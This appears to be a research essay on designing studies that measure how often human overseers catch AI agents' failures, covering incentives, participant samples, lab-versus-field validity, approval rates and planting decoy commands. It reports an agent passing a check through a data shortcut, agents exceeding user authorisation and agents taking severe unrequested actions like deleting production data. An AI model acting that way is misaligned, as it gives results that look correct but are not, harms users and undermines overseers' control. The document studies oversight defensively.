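### Four ways to add stakes

Bonuses and penalties can reproduce the relative harm of missed errors and false alarms. If a missed error is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm at work, its deduction can be 20 times as large, even though both sums are tiny. Base pay should be fair and never at risk, so researchers should provide a starting balance and take penalties out of that. Johnson paid everyone the full £4.50 whatever their accuracy, told them about the deception afterwards and asked them to confirm their consent. This treats participants fairly, but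 people who take part in many such studies may stop believing that mistakes will reduce their pay. To find out whether the money mattered, researchers can randomly assign participants to one of two bonus levels and compare how long each group spends on correct outputs. They can also ask participants at the end how much a missed error would have cost them, to check whether they understood the scheme.

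Having participants oversee an agent's work on their own projects imitates having to live with the result. A developer who needs a project on Monday has a reason to protect it that they wouldn't have with a stranger's project. To prevent real damage, researchers should plant failures only in a copy, reveal them before the participant leaves and get permission from whoever owns the code. They can judge whether participants cared by checking how many asked to keep the finished work. The disadvantage is that everyone reviews a different project, so researchers need more participants to tell whether people did well because they were good overseers or because their projects were easy.

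Making participants responsible to a named person imitates having to answer for a decision. Participants could sign each approval, knowing that a senior engineer will later discuss three of the approvals with them. This may encourage careful checking, as responsibility did for a developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose coworkers relied on him. But it may also encourage participants to do whatever is easiest to defend, such as rejecting anything unusual or following the AI. The engineer should come from outside the participant's firm, since employees can't freely agree to a test that their own manager will see. Longer written reasons are a sign that participants felt responsible, but if false alarms rise as much as catches, participants may only have become defensive.

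Competing tasks under a deadline imitate a normal workload, and time spent on one task is lost to the others. Holstein and colleagues used this method when they set a five-minute limit, expecting people to need 20 seconds to classify an image themselves. But the flat-bonus group accepted only 13% of the AI's labels outright and still got through 27 of the 30 images, at about 11 seconds each, so the deadline was looser than planned. Researchers can detect a loose deadline by recording how much work participants leave unfinished, and can use a workload questionnaire to measure how pressed they felt. This method is the easiest to justify ethically, because it requires no deception and little more than a warning that the session will be busy. The second task should resemble what overseers do between reviews, since a game with a high score could hold their attention more strongly than email does.

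Neither Holstein and colleagues nor Johnson tested using participants' own work or making them responsible to a named person, and Kaur and colleagues reviewed only money. The case for these two methods therefore rests on how jobs work, without experimental results to support it. For most oversight studies, competing work is a sensible first addition, because unlimited time is easy to remove and probably inflates the catch rate. It shouldn't be the only addition, because a deadline with no penalty for missed errors makes accepting everything the best policy again.

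### Can money stand in for professional liability?

A radiologist who misses a tumour may face a lawsuit, lose their licence and have to live with what happened to the patient. A £4.50 bonus seems an absurd imitation of these consequences. Besides being much smaller, the bonus arrives within the hour and depends on a known rule, while liability is rare, delayed and uncertain. Holstein and colleagues concede that their payments leave out career prospects, relationships with colleagues and professional commitment. They also say that expertise and serious consequences could make the effects of incentives stronger or weaker.

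A defender of paid experiments can reply that professionals seldom feel the threat of liability in each decision. A radiologist with 60 scans left to read has a deadline today and a small chance of a lawsuit in three years. If immediate pressures mostly determine how carefully people check, a laboratory can reproduce much of the job. Holstein and colleagues mention medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as fields where heavy caseloads make effort burdensome and pay may not reflect the value of independent judgment.

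This reply works better for relative claims than for absolute ones. If an interface raises the catch rate at both a low and a high bonus, its advantage probably doesn't depend on small changes in the stakes. But finding that people catch 40% of failures at £1.50 and 42% at £4.50 wouldn't show that they catch about 40% when their licence is at risk. Liability could also change what people regard as safe. If a hospital's rules treat the AI's reading as the standard, a doctor who wrongly overrides it may be in more trouble than one who makes the same mistake by following it. A bonus for accuracy wouldn't reveal the effect of those rules, because it rewards correct overrides and correct acceptances equally. A study for that hospital should give participants its actual rules on overriding the AI and have them write the justification that a real override would require.

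## Choosing who takes part

Giving participants a hospital's rules on overriding AI is of little use if they can't read a scan. Takeover researchers needed only people who could drive, and they often recruited students or a carmaker's employees. Hock and colleagues warn that students recruited at a laboratory differ little in age, education and experience. They advise researchers to include people who aren't students, and to discuss how a narrow sample may have affected the results. Samples also tend to be small because simulator time is expensive, so one unusual driver can shift the average.

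They also advise care in writing the recruitment advertisement. Someone who signs up to try autonomous driving may not want to switch it off, which would spoil a study of how long people leave it on. Researchers can ask participants at the end of the study why they signed up.

The sample in an oversight study should match the people who will do the job. A mixed sample makes sense for driving because all sorts of people drive. The people who check an AI system's reading of mammograms are a much narrower group, and a mixture of students, shop assistants and pensioners doesn't represent them.

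### Who takes part in AI research

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accept an AI system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The studies had about 309 participants on average. In 20 of the studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. In 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Half of the 22 acknowledged the limitation.

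The review covers only peer-reviewed work and excludes studies that recorded how often people agreed with the AI but not whether they should have, so samples may differ in the rest of the literature. But the 22 studies used measures close to a catch rate, so a published catch rate will probably describe lay people.

### Knowing what the AI doesn't know

How well people can oversee an AI system depends on how often they know, or can find out, the right answer when the AI is wrong. Expertise therefore doesn't guarantee good oversight of a strong system, and lay people can be good overseers of a weak one.

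Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 250 wrong. Its overseer knows the answers to 100 of those 250, corrects the model on these and accepts everything else, catching 40% of the errors without examining the model's reasoning. The firm then switches to a better model that gets only 50 wrong. If the new model has mainly learned things that people like the overseer already knew, the overseer may know the answers to only five of the 50, and so catch only 10% of the errors.

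| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 1,000 | 250 | 50 |
| Wrong answers the overseer can correct | 100 | 5 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 10% |
| Correct answers after oversight | 850 | 955 |

The overseer knows as much as before, and more of the final answers are correct. But a firm that relied on the old catch rate would expect 30 of the remaining 50 wrong answers to get through, when in fact 45 would. The drop in the catch rate depends on which errors the new model avoids. If it avoided them at random, the overseer would still know the correct answers to about 20 of the 50, and the catch rate would stay at 40%.

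Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspect that something like this explains an encouraging result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a second set of data, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. We would expect this pattern if people answered quickly when they knew the answer or simply accepted the model's, and gained little from questioning it at length.

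The evidence is indirect, because a hard question can lead to both a long conversation and a wrong answer. The pattern was also absent from the reading comprehension questions, on which people with the model had also done better than people or the model alone. The reanalysis is therefore a reason to doubt part of the earlier result, but it does not show that participants could not evaluate the model's answers.

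### Two experiments with people who knew little

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), topics that few participants would know. Every question had two possible answers. Participants learned that the AI was usually but not always right, and its initial answers were right 75% of the time.

In one experiment, 192 people recruited through Prolific answered four questions each. They guessed first, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, without using the web. In the other, 106 British freelancers recruited through Upwork worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer to each question, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. A separate group of ten did the research without seeing any AI answer.

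| Experiment | Without AI | With AI | Accepting every initial AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, chat with the model | 55% (first guess) | 71% | 75% |
| Upwork, online research | 73% (separate group of ten) | 74%, or 73% with research suggestions | 75% |

The Prolific participants improved a great deal with the model's help, but would have done even better if they had always accepted its initial answers. The model's initial answer was wrong on exactly one question per participant, and 72 of the 192 participants (38%) ended up with the right answer to that question. In 20 of those 72 cases, GPT-3.5 had supported the right answer during the chat. In 40, participants had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the information they got, or both. The overall accuracy implies that when the model's initial answer was correct, participants did not end up with the right answer about 18% of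 the time. Together, these rates give a sensitivity of only about 0.6 by the signal detection calculation used earlier.

Half of the Prolific participants could also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. They did better than the others when the model's initial answer was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis. Overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

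The freelancers' results are more puzzling. The ten people without AI did about as well as the model, so proper research could evidently turn up the answer. Two of them, with 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Those 106 were on average no more accurate than the model. After their research they had become more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, even in a later wave of the study that paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Ten people recruited separately are too few to prove this, especially as two others in the group scored 50% and 58%. The results are still a reason not to use people's accuracy without AI as a measure of how well they will catch its errors.

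Both models date from 2023. Overseers with the same knowledge would probably add less to a current model's answers on law or surgery, so these experiments give no reason to expect overseers to catch a larger share of errors now.

### Do professionals catch more?

Knowing the subject should help, and in Dissanayake and colleagues' study the more advanced programmers did have a higher catch rate. Two large experiments studied professionals, but both were designed to test the effect of changing the supposed source of the work, not the effect of expertise.

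Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, had 1,339 Greek teachers review one student exercise each. Each exercise came with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system, and a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. The proposed grade was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four right answers and a fair grade of 8, and too lenient for the others, which had one right answer and a fair grade of 2. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

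When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points away if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 if it was labelled as the AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the grade was too lenient, the gap was 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

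A teacher who left the grade at 5 would have been three points off. The average gap was therefore still between 46% and 64% of the original error, although the answers on the list were already marked. The teachers hardly needed the first three of the four steps from a failure to its correction. They had to add up the right answers and be willing to change the grade. The fair grade may have been less obvious to some of them, since a teacher can give the five answers different weights, and several commented that grading should take account of illness or learning difficulties. But the effect of the AI label persisted when the researchers moved the fair grade by a point in either direction.

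In real marking, teachers have to find the mistakes themselves, often when tired or short of time. They also know the pupil, who may complain. The experiment shows that experts can leave an error partly uncorrected even with the evidence in front of them. It can't show whether experts catch more errors than lay people, because no lay people took part.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to ordinary reviewing in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, then invited them to an experiment about a week later. Participants received five job descriptions or budget documents containing planted errors. Depending on their group, they were told the documents came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that managers had 20 minutes to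 review as many documents as they could and that 813 responses were reliable.

The labels made no significant difference overall. But managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts caught 7 percentage points fewer errors when the documents came from an "AI employee" than when they came from an AI tool. This is a relative drop of 16%, which implies catch rates of roughly 37% and 44%. These managers made up 23% of those surveyed. If their share was the same in the experiment and each response came from a different manager, only about 60 of them saw each label. The figures also come from a preliminary draft, so the finding needs replication before anyone bases a policy on it.

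Managers in the subgroup were also 22 percentage points more likely to ask for further review when the work came from an "AI employee". At work, a second reviewer might have found some of the errors they missed. A study that counts only the errors the first reviewer catches can therefore make an organisation look less ready than it is, though the second reviewer may assume that the first one checked properly.

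These managers review such documents in their jobs, but both implied catch rates are below 50%. We can't infer from these rates how the managers would do at their own firms. They had about four minutes per document if they wanted to finish all five, and they didn't know the business behind the budget. They also had a reason to look for errors, because the earlier survey had ended with a short document to check for mistakes. As with the teachers, there was no lay group for comparison.

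A direct test would compare professionals and lay people on the same failures, with the same time and tools. Until more researchers run such tests, it is reasonable to expect experts to interpret evidence better than lay people, but rash to assume that they will look for it or act on it.

### When participants ask another AI

Researchers who recruit online can't easily tell whether participants did the work themselves. If a participant pastes an agent's output into a chatbot and asks what is wrong with it, the study measures the chatbot's oversight of the agent rather than the participant's.

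Chatbot use can raise or lower the measured catch rate, depending on how many failures the chatbot catches. Suppose people catch 40% of failures with one interface and 60% with another, but a fifth of them use a chatbot that catches 90% with either interface. The study will report 50% and 66%, so both rates will be too high and the difference will shrink from 20 points to 16. If the chatbot has the same blind spots as the agent and catches only 10%, the reported rates will be 34% and 50%, which are too low. A relative claim is safer than an absolute one here too, as long as the same share of each group uses a chatbot. The shares may differ, because people have more reason to ask for help when an interface is confusing.

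Recchia and colleagues forbade their freelancers to use chatbots and had them record their screens. These precautions are sensible, but 106 people answering 48 questions each, at 20 minutes per question, would produce about 1,700 hours of video. A screen recording also doesn't show a phone on the desk or guarantee who is at the keyboard. The study allowed substitutes, and at least one freelancer passed the task to somebody else. Supervised sessions solve most of these problems but cost more and limit who can take part.

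Banning AI help is also unrealistic if overseers use AI at work, as some developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study did when reviewing code. Researchers should then give all participants the assistant that overseers would have and log its use. They can report separately the catches that participants made after consulting it. If real overseers have no such assistant, researchers can forbid participants to use one, record their screens and ask them afterwards whether they had help, promising that the answer won't affect their pay.

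### When volunteers differ from assigned overseers

Even a study that recruits from the right profession may attract unusual members of it. Volunteers may be curious about AI, while colleagues assigned to oversee it may find the work dull or worry about being replaced. Bored overseers might check less thoroughly than volunteers, and worried ones more thoroughly, so relying on volunteers could bias the catch rate in either direction.

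In the teacher experiment, the AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology. It had no clear effect on older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree or those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues caution that the differences between some of these groups are uncertain. If the differences are real, a study that attracts mainly technology enthusiasts would exaggerate how much a profession defers to AI.

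Quality checks add a further bias, usually towards careful people. The Prolific participants needed an approval rate of at least 97% on earlier tasks, and Recchia and colleagues replaced those who averaged less than two minutes per question. The freelancers had first completed a small version of the task to the researchers' satisfaction. Such checks remove people who aren't really taking part, but they can also remove hasty people, and some people assigned to oversee AI are hasty. If 70% of a firm's overseers are careful and catch half of all failures, while the other 30% are hasty and catch a tenth, the firm's catch rate is 38%, but a study that screens out the hasty ones will report 50%.

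A deployer can reduce these problems by drawing names at random from the staff who will do the job and letting them take part during paid working hours. Participation has to remain voluntary, and managers shouldn't see individual results. The researchers should then report how many people declined, because the results can depend heavily on who stayed away. Suppose they invite 100 overseers, and the 40 who accept catch 60% of failures. The rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 24%, if the other 60 would have caught nothing, to 84%, if they would have caught everything. Neither extreme is likely, and researchers can narrow the range by comparing the two groups' experience and normal workload, or by offering more money to a few of those who declined, chosen at random, to take part.

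### Professionals, trained lay people or crowd workers

An absolute claim about expert work should be tested on people who do that work, because there is no good substitute for them. They should match the staff in question in specialty as well as profession, since a radiologist who reads chest scans may miss things in a mammogram. They should also have about as much experience with the tool, because supervision habits change with use. Recruiting enough of them is difficult. Detecting a difference between catch rates of 40% and 60% takes about 97 people per group if each encounters one planted failure, and few hospitals can release that many radiologists. A study with a small professional sample may have to accept a wide confidence interval.

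Trained lay people are suitable participants for studies of jobs that employers will give to people with a few days' training, such as checking whether a customer service agent followed the refund policy. Researchers should give participants the same training, then use a short test to check whether they know about as much as the real staff. This can be expensive. Recchia and colleagues paid their freelancers at least $840 each, or roughly $90,000 in total before bonuses.

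Researchers also have a scientific reason to use lay people. They can't yet directly test, in every field, how experts will oversee a future AI system that knows more than the experts do. They can instead study lay people overseeing a present system that knows more than the lay people do, and have experts determine the right answers. But experts also know which sources to trust and what a plausible mistake looks like, so results from lay people could make future oversight look worse than it will be. The results could also make it look better, because many of the Prolific participants who corrected GPT-3.5 did so after it contradicted itself, and a stronger model may be wrong without contradicting itself. Such studies are useful for learning what goes wrong when overseers know less than the AI, but their catch rates don't predict how often experts will catch errors.

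Researchers should use crowd workers without special training only to compare designs, and only on features that don't depend on knowledge of the subject. For example, crowd workers can show whether people notice a warning sooner at the top of the screen than at the bottom. They are poorly suited to testing an interface that displays the clinical guideline the AI applied. Seeing the guideline might raise radiologists' catch rate from 50% to 65% but leave crowd workers' at 20%, because they can't use it. A plain-language explanation might help only crowd workers, so the better design for them could be the worse one for radiologists. Researchers can use crowd workers to discard designs that nobody understands, then test the remaining ones on professionals.

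### What to report about the sample

Readers learn very little from the statement "Participants were experienced professionals." In a useful report, researchers first describe the intended overseers and then explain how the participants differ from them in specialty, training, experience with the tool and authority to overrule it. They also state how they advertised the study, how many people they invited, how many took part, whom they excluded and why, and what outside help they allowed.

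The report should also show what participants know relative to the AI. The best way is to have a separate group of similar people do the same tasks without the AI, and to report how well they did on the tasks it got wrong. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which provides this information without a second group. But overseers at work usually see the AI's output first, and people who have already committed to an answer may defend it more stubbornly.

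Two studies with the same catch rate of 40% can look very different once readers know how well similar people do the AI's failed tasks alone. If people working alone get 80% of those tasks right, participants knew enough to catch twice as many failures and seem to have deferred to the AI. If people alone get only 10% right, participants must have made most of their catches by examining the AI's work. A warning against deference might help in the first case, while better access to evidence would be more useful in the second. Readers also need the AI model's name and version and its accuracy on the same tasks. If a deployer has since moved to a stronger model, it should at least test people working alone on the tasks the new model fails before relying on the old catch rate.

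## Checking laboratory results against real work

A researcher can fix every defect covered so far and still not know how often people catch failures at work. Suppose a hospital's own radiologists each meet one planted failure during a realistic workload, with a sensible bonus, and catch 40% of them. Each design choice should have made that figure more accurate, but the study can't show how far off it still is. Some of the remaining errors may raise the figure and others lower it, so the rate at work could be 25% or 55%. Researchers would have to measure the same thing at work to find out.

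### The same task in a simulator and on a motorway

Takeover researchers have tried checking simulator results against real driving. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 26 people in a driving simulator with 12 others who drove a Tesla on two British motorways, with a safety driver beside them. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a recorded voice asked them to hand control to the automation or take it back, and they did so when they felt it was safe.

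| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to take control back | 4.56 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Slowest time to take control back | 25.75 seconds | 15.41 seconds |
| Median time to hand control over | 4.20 seconds | 3.18 seconds |

Drivers took over more slowly in the simulator than a separate group did in Teslas on the road. Eriksson and colleagues think the main reason is that people feel more at risk in real traffic. They also mention as reasons that simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen, while Tesla drivers could use a stalk beside the wheel, and that only the Tesla group had used driver assistance before.

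In both the simulator and the motorway trials, most people responded within a few seconds and a few took far longer, and the two groups rated their workload similarly. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that the simulator lacks absolute validity but has strong relative validity, meaning that the direction or relative size of an effect carries over to the road. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.97 between the simulator and motorway times for taking back control.

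That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers sorted each set of times from fastest to slowest before calculating it. This paired the fastest simulator time with the fastest motorway time, the second fastest with the second fastest, and so on. Two sorted lists with a similar shape will nearly always correlate strongly. The result can't show that people who are quick in the simulator are also quick on the road, because no one was tested in both.

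A test of relative validity also needs at least two conditions in each setting, to see whether they rank in the same order. The only such pair here is handing control over and taking it back. In the simulator, taking control back was 0.36 seconds slower than handing it over, but on the motorway it was 0.10 seconds faster. The differences are small and the controls weren't the same, so this hardly refutes relative validity, but it doesn't support it either.

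A field comparison can only expose defects that the field study avoids. The motorway drives shared one with the simulator, since both groups received so many takeover requests that they must have been waiting for the next one. Even if the results had matched perfectly, they would not have shown how drivers respond when they don't expect to take over.

### Radiologists rereading their own cases

Breast screening allows a closer comparison, because the same person can read the same images twice. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, gave each of ten experienced screen readers in New South Wales 200 examinations that the reader had already reported on in the clinic. A full set contained 10 cancers the reader had caught, 10 the reader had missed but colleagues had caught, 20 healthy women the reader had recalled for further tests, and 160 the reader had correctly cleared,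 so cancer was far more common than in ordinary screening. The readers didn't know what the sets contained.

Five of the ten readers read their set of mammograms once in their own clinic and once in a laboratory set up like it, at least four months apart. The other five read theirs in the laboratory without the women's earlier mammograms, which readers normally use for comparison. Soh and colleagues also had five more readers go through one of the sets twice under identical conditions, to see how much readers disagree with themselves.

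They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. For two readings, W is 0.5 when the readings are unrelated, so it is easier to interpret when converted to an ordinary rank correlation (2W − 1).

| Comparison | Kendall's W | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original report and test in the clinic | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Original report and test in the laboratory | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Original report and laboratory test without earlier images | 0.69 | 0.38 |
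| Two identical laboratory tests (other readers) | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Agreement between test and clinic was modest, but not much worse than agreement between two identical tests. Moving from the clinic to the laboratory made almost no difference, whereas taking away the earlier images lowered agreement somewhat. Someone designing an oversight study might infer that the setting matters less than the information available. If overseers can normally scroll back through the whole conversation with an agent, they should be able to do so in the study.

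Soh and colleagues also found signs that readers did better in the tests than in the clinic. Overall accuracy was significantly higher in the tests in 4 of the 15 comparisons and significantly lower in none. The median share of cancers caught was also higher, though not significantly. Soh and colleagues suggest that readers may have been more careful under scrutiny, or that the high frequency of cancers in the tests affected them.

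The choice of cases could produce the same pattern. Each full set was built so that the reader had originally caught only half of its cancers. A reader with an 80% chance of catching any given cancer would catch about 16 of 20 when shown 10 earlier hits and 10 earlier misses again. Performance would seem to have risen from 50% to 80% without any change in ability. Some cancers are harder to see than others, so the true effect of this selection must be smaller. But when the five other readers went through one of these sets, they caught a median of 70% of its cancers both times, which suggests that many of the original misses were not especially hard. A firm that tests its staff on incidents they missed at work would have the same problem, and the laboratory results would make them look better than they are.

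An earlier comparison, *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), found the opposite. In the laboratory, nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others they hadn't. On average they did significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another there (p < 0.01). Soh and colleagues point out that these radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory.

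No single correction converts laboratory results into field results, so a deployer needs its own comparison. Suppose a firm's overseers catch 60% of a set of failures in the laboratory and 40% of similar failures at work, and then catch 75% in a laboratory test of a new interface. If the catch rate is always a third lower at work, they should catch 50% there with the new interface. If it is always 20 percentage points lower, they should catch 55%, and if work shifts their threshold by a fixed amount, the signal detection calculation gives 57%. One field measurement has therefore narrowed the forecast to between 50% and 57%, provided the new interface helps busy overseers at work as much as it helps laboratory participants.

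### Fake weapons and fake emails

Getting the 40% is the difficult part, because nobody knows how many real failures overseers miss. Some organisations solve this by planting failures in live work. In threat image projection, software in an airport's baggage scanner adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, or shows a bag that doesn't exist. After the screener flags or passes the bag, a message explains that the threat was artificial. In simulated phishing, an employer sends staff an imitation of the emails criminals use to steal passwords, and records who clicks on the link.

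Both methods test the people who do the job, on an ordinary day with their usual workload. The organisation also knows where the failures are, so it can count the ones people miss. But both methods measure readiness less directly than they seem to.

A scanner can only project the threats in its library. Screeners who see the same pictures repeatedly may learn to recognise them, and an image pasted into a bag may look slightly different from a real object. The planted threats also make threats more common, and the messages about them train the screener, much as bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones in search experiments. The result describes screeners who regularly receive artificial threats, so it applies to an airport that never switches the system off but not to one without it. The test also stops before anyone opens the bag, so it can't show whether a colleague who searched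 it would have found the weapon.

A catch is harder to define in a phishing test. In an invented example, an employer sends a fake email to 1,000 people. Four hundred never open it, 50 click on the link, 150 report it and 400 read it and do nothing. The employer could claim that 95% of its staff passed, because only 50 people clicked. Among the 600 who opened the email, 92% avoided the link but only 25% reported it, and only a report protects anyone else. The click rate also depends on how convincing the email is, so it may fall from one month to the next only because the second email was less convincing. Once someone warns the office, other people's results depend partly on that warning.

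The same ambiguity arises with agents. If a developer goes to lunch without answering a prompt to approve a dangerous command, the command doesn't run, but nobody has noticed the danger. Researchers should decide beforehand how to count such cases, and should record whether the prompt was on screen while the overseer was working.

### Why an approval rate is not a catch rate

Records of ordinary use are easier to collect than results from planted failures, and they cover far more people. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of the agent's approval prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting on a task. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, though it may well be true, and the experiment with a planted dangerous command also suggests it.

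The share of prompts that users reject is made up of two parts:

rejection rate = *p* × catch rate + (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate,

where *p* is the share of prompts that are harmful. In the running example, 20 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful. If each comes with a prompt and the overseers approve 97%, they reject 300. All 20 harmful actions could be among those 300, or none of them could. The catch rate is then 100% or 0%, with the same approval rate. The approval rate limits the catch rate only when failures are more common than rejections. If 10% of the prompts were harmful, overseers who rejected 3% of prompts could catch at most 30% of the failures.

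The 39% is no easier to interpret. People may reject a plan because the agent misunderstood them, they have had a better idea, or they prefer another approach. The figure does show that users don't approve everything Claude Code proposes. To show that they oversee plans better than commands, we would need to know how many of each were bad.

Approval rates also leave out the actions nobody was asked about. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and that 49.5% of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands automatically. Most of these rules cover programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. The 97% approval rate covers only the remaining prompts, and it will change as users add rules, even if they read those prompts as carefully as before. In March 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 93%. The rejection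 rate seems to have more than halved within months, which might reflect growing fatigue, a better agent or a change in who was using it.

### Comparing harm in flagged sessions

Records of harm come closer to what a deployer wants to know. Anthropic studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that was rated 7 or higher for severity and that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Deleting rows from a production database is severe enough to count. In auto mode, where a classifier decides whether to approve actions, the share was 2.4%.

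These are shares of flagged sessions, so the number of harmful sessions also depends on how many the pipeline flags in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 63 would contain serious harm. If it flagged 4,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they run longer and do more, 96 would. Auto mode would then have more sessions with serious harm, despite the lower share among those flagged. It is just as possible that the pipeline flags more manual sessions, in which case manual approval could be even worse than the published gap suggests. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of flagged sessions for either mode.

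The users had also chosen their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people personally review the agent's actions during high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who follow this advice will use manual approval for the work that could do the most damage, so some of the 6.3% will result from the work rather than the oversight. Other users may keep manual approval because they are new and have never changed the default.

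A developer may read a risky command, understand it and approve it, perhaps reasonably. If the model rating the session doesn't count that approval as an explicit request, the rating scales still record the session as unrequested harm. Even perfect ratings would combine the miss rate, which is how often the user let a harmful action happen, with how often the agent attempted one.

A company that changes its default mode could get a better comparison with little extra work. It could switch randomly chosen accounts a month before the rest, then compare serious harm per 1,000 sessions between the two groups, keeping users who switch back in their assigned group. This would show the effect of the default without relying on people's own choice of mode. It still wouldn't measure the catch rate, because the count would miss harmful actions that users stopped.

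### Looking for the failures nobody noticed

To calculate a catch rate from records, researchers need to count misses as well as catches, but misses rarely come to light on their own. Anthropic collected 52 real examples of its agent exceeding what users had authorised, drawn from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. This is a sensible way to collect test cases for a classifier, but a human catch rate calculated from them would be badly skewed, because every refusal is on record while a failure missed at the time is included only if somebody finds it later.

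Experts could check a random sample of the actions that overseers approved, but at a failure rate of 0.2%, a sample of 1,000 would contain at most two failures on average. A classifier can help by picking out the actions most likely to be harmful. Suppose it selects 500 of 10,000 approved actions, and the experts find 18 failures among them. They then check 500 of the other 9,500 at random and find none. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%, or 57 more failures among the 9,500, so the overseers may have missed anywhere from 18 to 75 failures. To narrow this range, the experts would have to check thousands of harmless actions. Otherwise, the catch rate covers only the kinds of failure the classifier can find.

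Records are more dependable for designing a study. They show how many prompts people see in a day, how long the agent usually goes without a mistake, which permissions people have given it and what the known failures look like. Researchers need these facts to make a laboratory session resemble the job.

### What an observer sees that a log doesn't

Some failures don't appear even in complete records, because they are failures only by the standards of the people doing the work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes several such failures from a computational biology laboratory where a team tests AI agents on routine research tasks.

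In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With another batch of flies, the same shortcut could have produced a wrong answer.

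He also described an error that leaves even less of a trace. An agent has to line up several files frame by frame to label when a fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs without errors, so a log would record a successful run, and the graph looks plausible.

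Passi and Singh also saw the researcher check such work by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, rather than reading everything the agent had done. The legs should alternate when a fly walks, so if they didn't, he knew something had gone wrong earlier. An oversight study that gave him a finished table and no way to draw this plot would take away his best check. But the plot can look normal when the labels are one frame out, so a study that planted only errors visible in the plot would exaggerate how much he catches.

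This kind of fieldwork helps researchers decide what counts as a failure, which failures to plant and which tools participants need, but it doesn't provide a catch rate. The team was also testing agents rather than relying on them for its own experiments, and it examined their work after each run. Testers have more time and more reason to look for errors than a biologist working to a deadline. The team still took the fruit fly answer for a success at first, so such a biologist might never have questioned it.

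### Planting a failure safely

A deployer that needs an absolute claim will sometimes have to plant failures in its own live work. One starting point is to change only the text of an approval prompt, as Anthropic did in its experiment with paid testers. But the procedure also has to protect the real databases, customers and colleagues involved in live work.

To get consent, the deployer tells its overseers some weeks or months before the first test that a few of the prompts or reports they see over the next half-year may be tests, and that they can decline to take part without giving a reason. It doesn't say when the tests will come. The announcement will make some people more watchful for a while, so the first test should wait until it is no longer fresh in their minds. Managers shouldn't learn who declined or how any individual did. Where the work affects outsiders, such as patients, the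 researchers should invent a case instead of altering a real one, and an ethics board should approve the plan.

The researchers then hold back an action the agent has requested and show the overseer a dangerous command in its place, one that would make sense at that point in the task. Neither command runs, whatever the overseer answers to the fake request. The overseer then learns that it was a test and decides on the original request. The agent mustn't receive the answer to the fake request, because it might change its approach after a refusal.

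A fake command needs more than one safeguard against being run. It should exist only as text on the screen, with no connection to the system that executes commands. It should also name a target whose loss would do no harm, because a careful developer may copy the command into another window to see what it does. A decoy folder with realistic contents works better than one that doesn't exist, because developers who check would notice a missing folder and realize they were being tested. For finished work, researchers can put the error into a copy of the report or code and block anyone from releasing or merging that copy.

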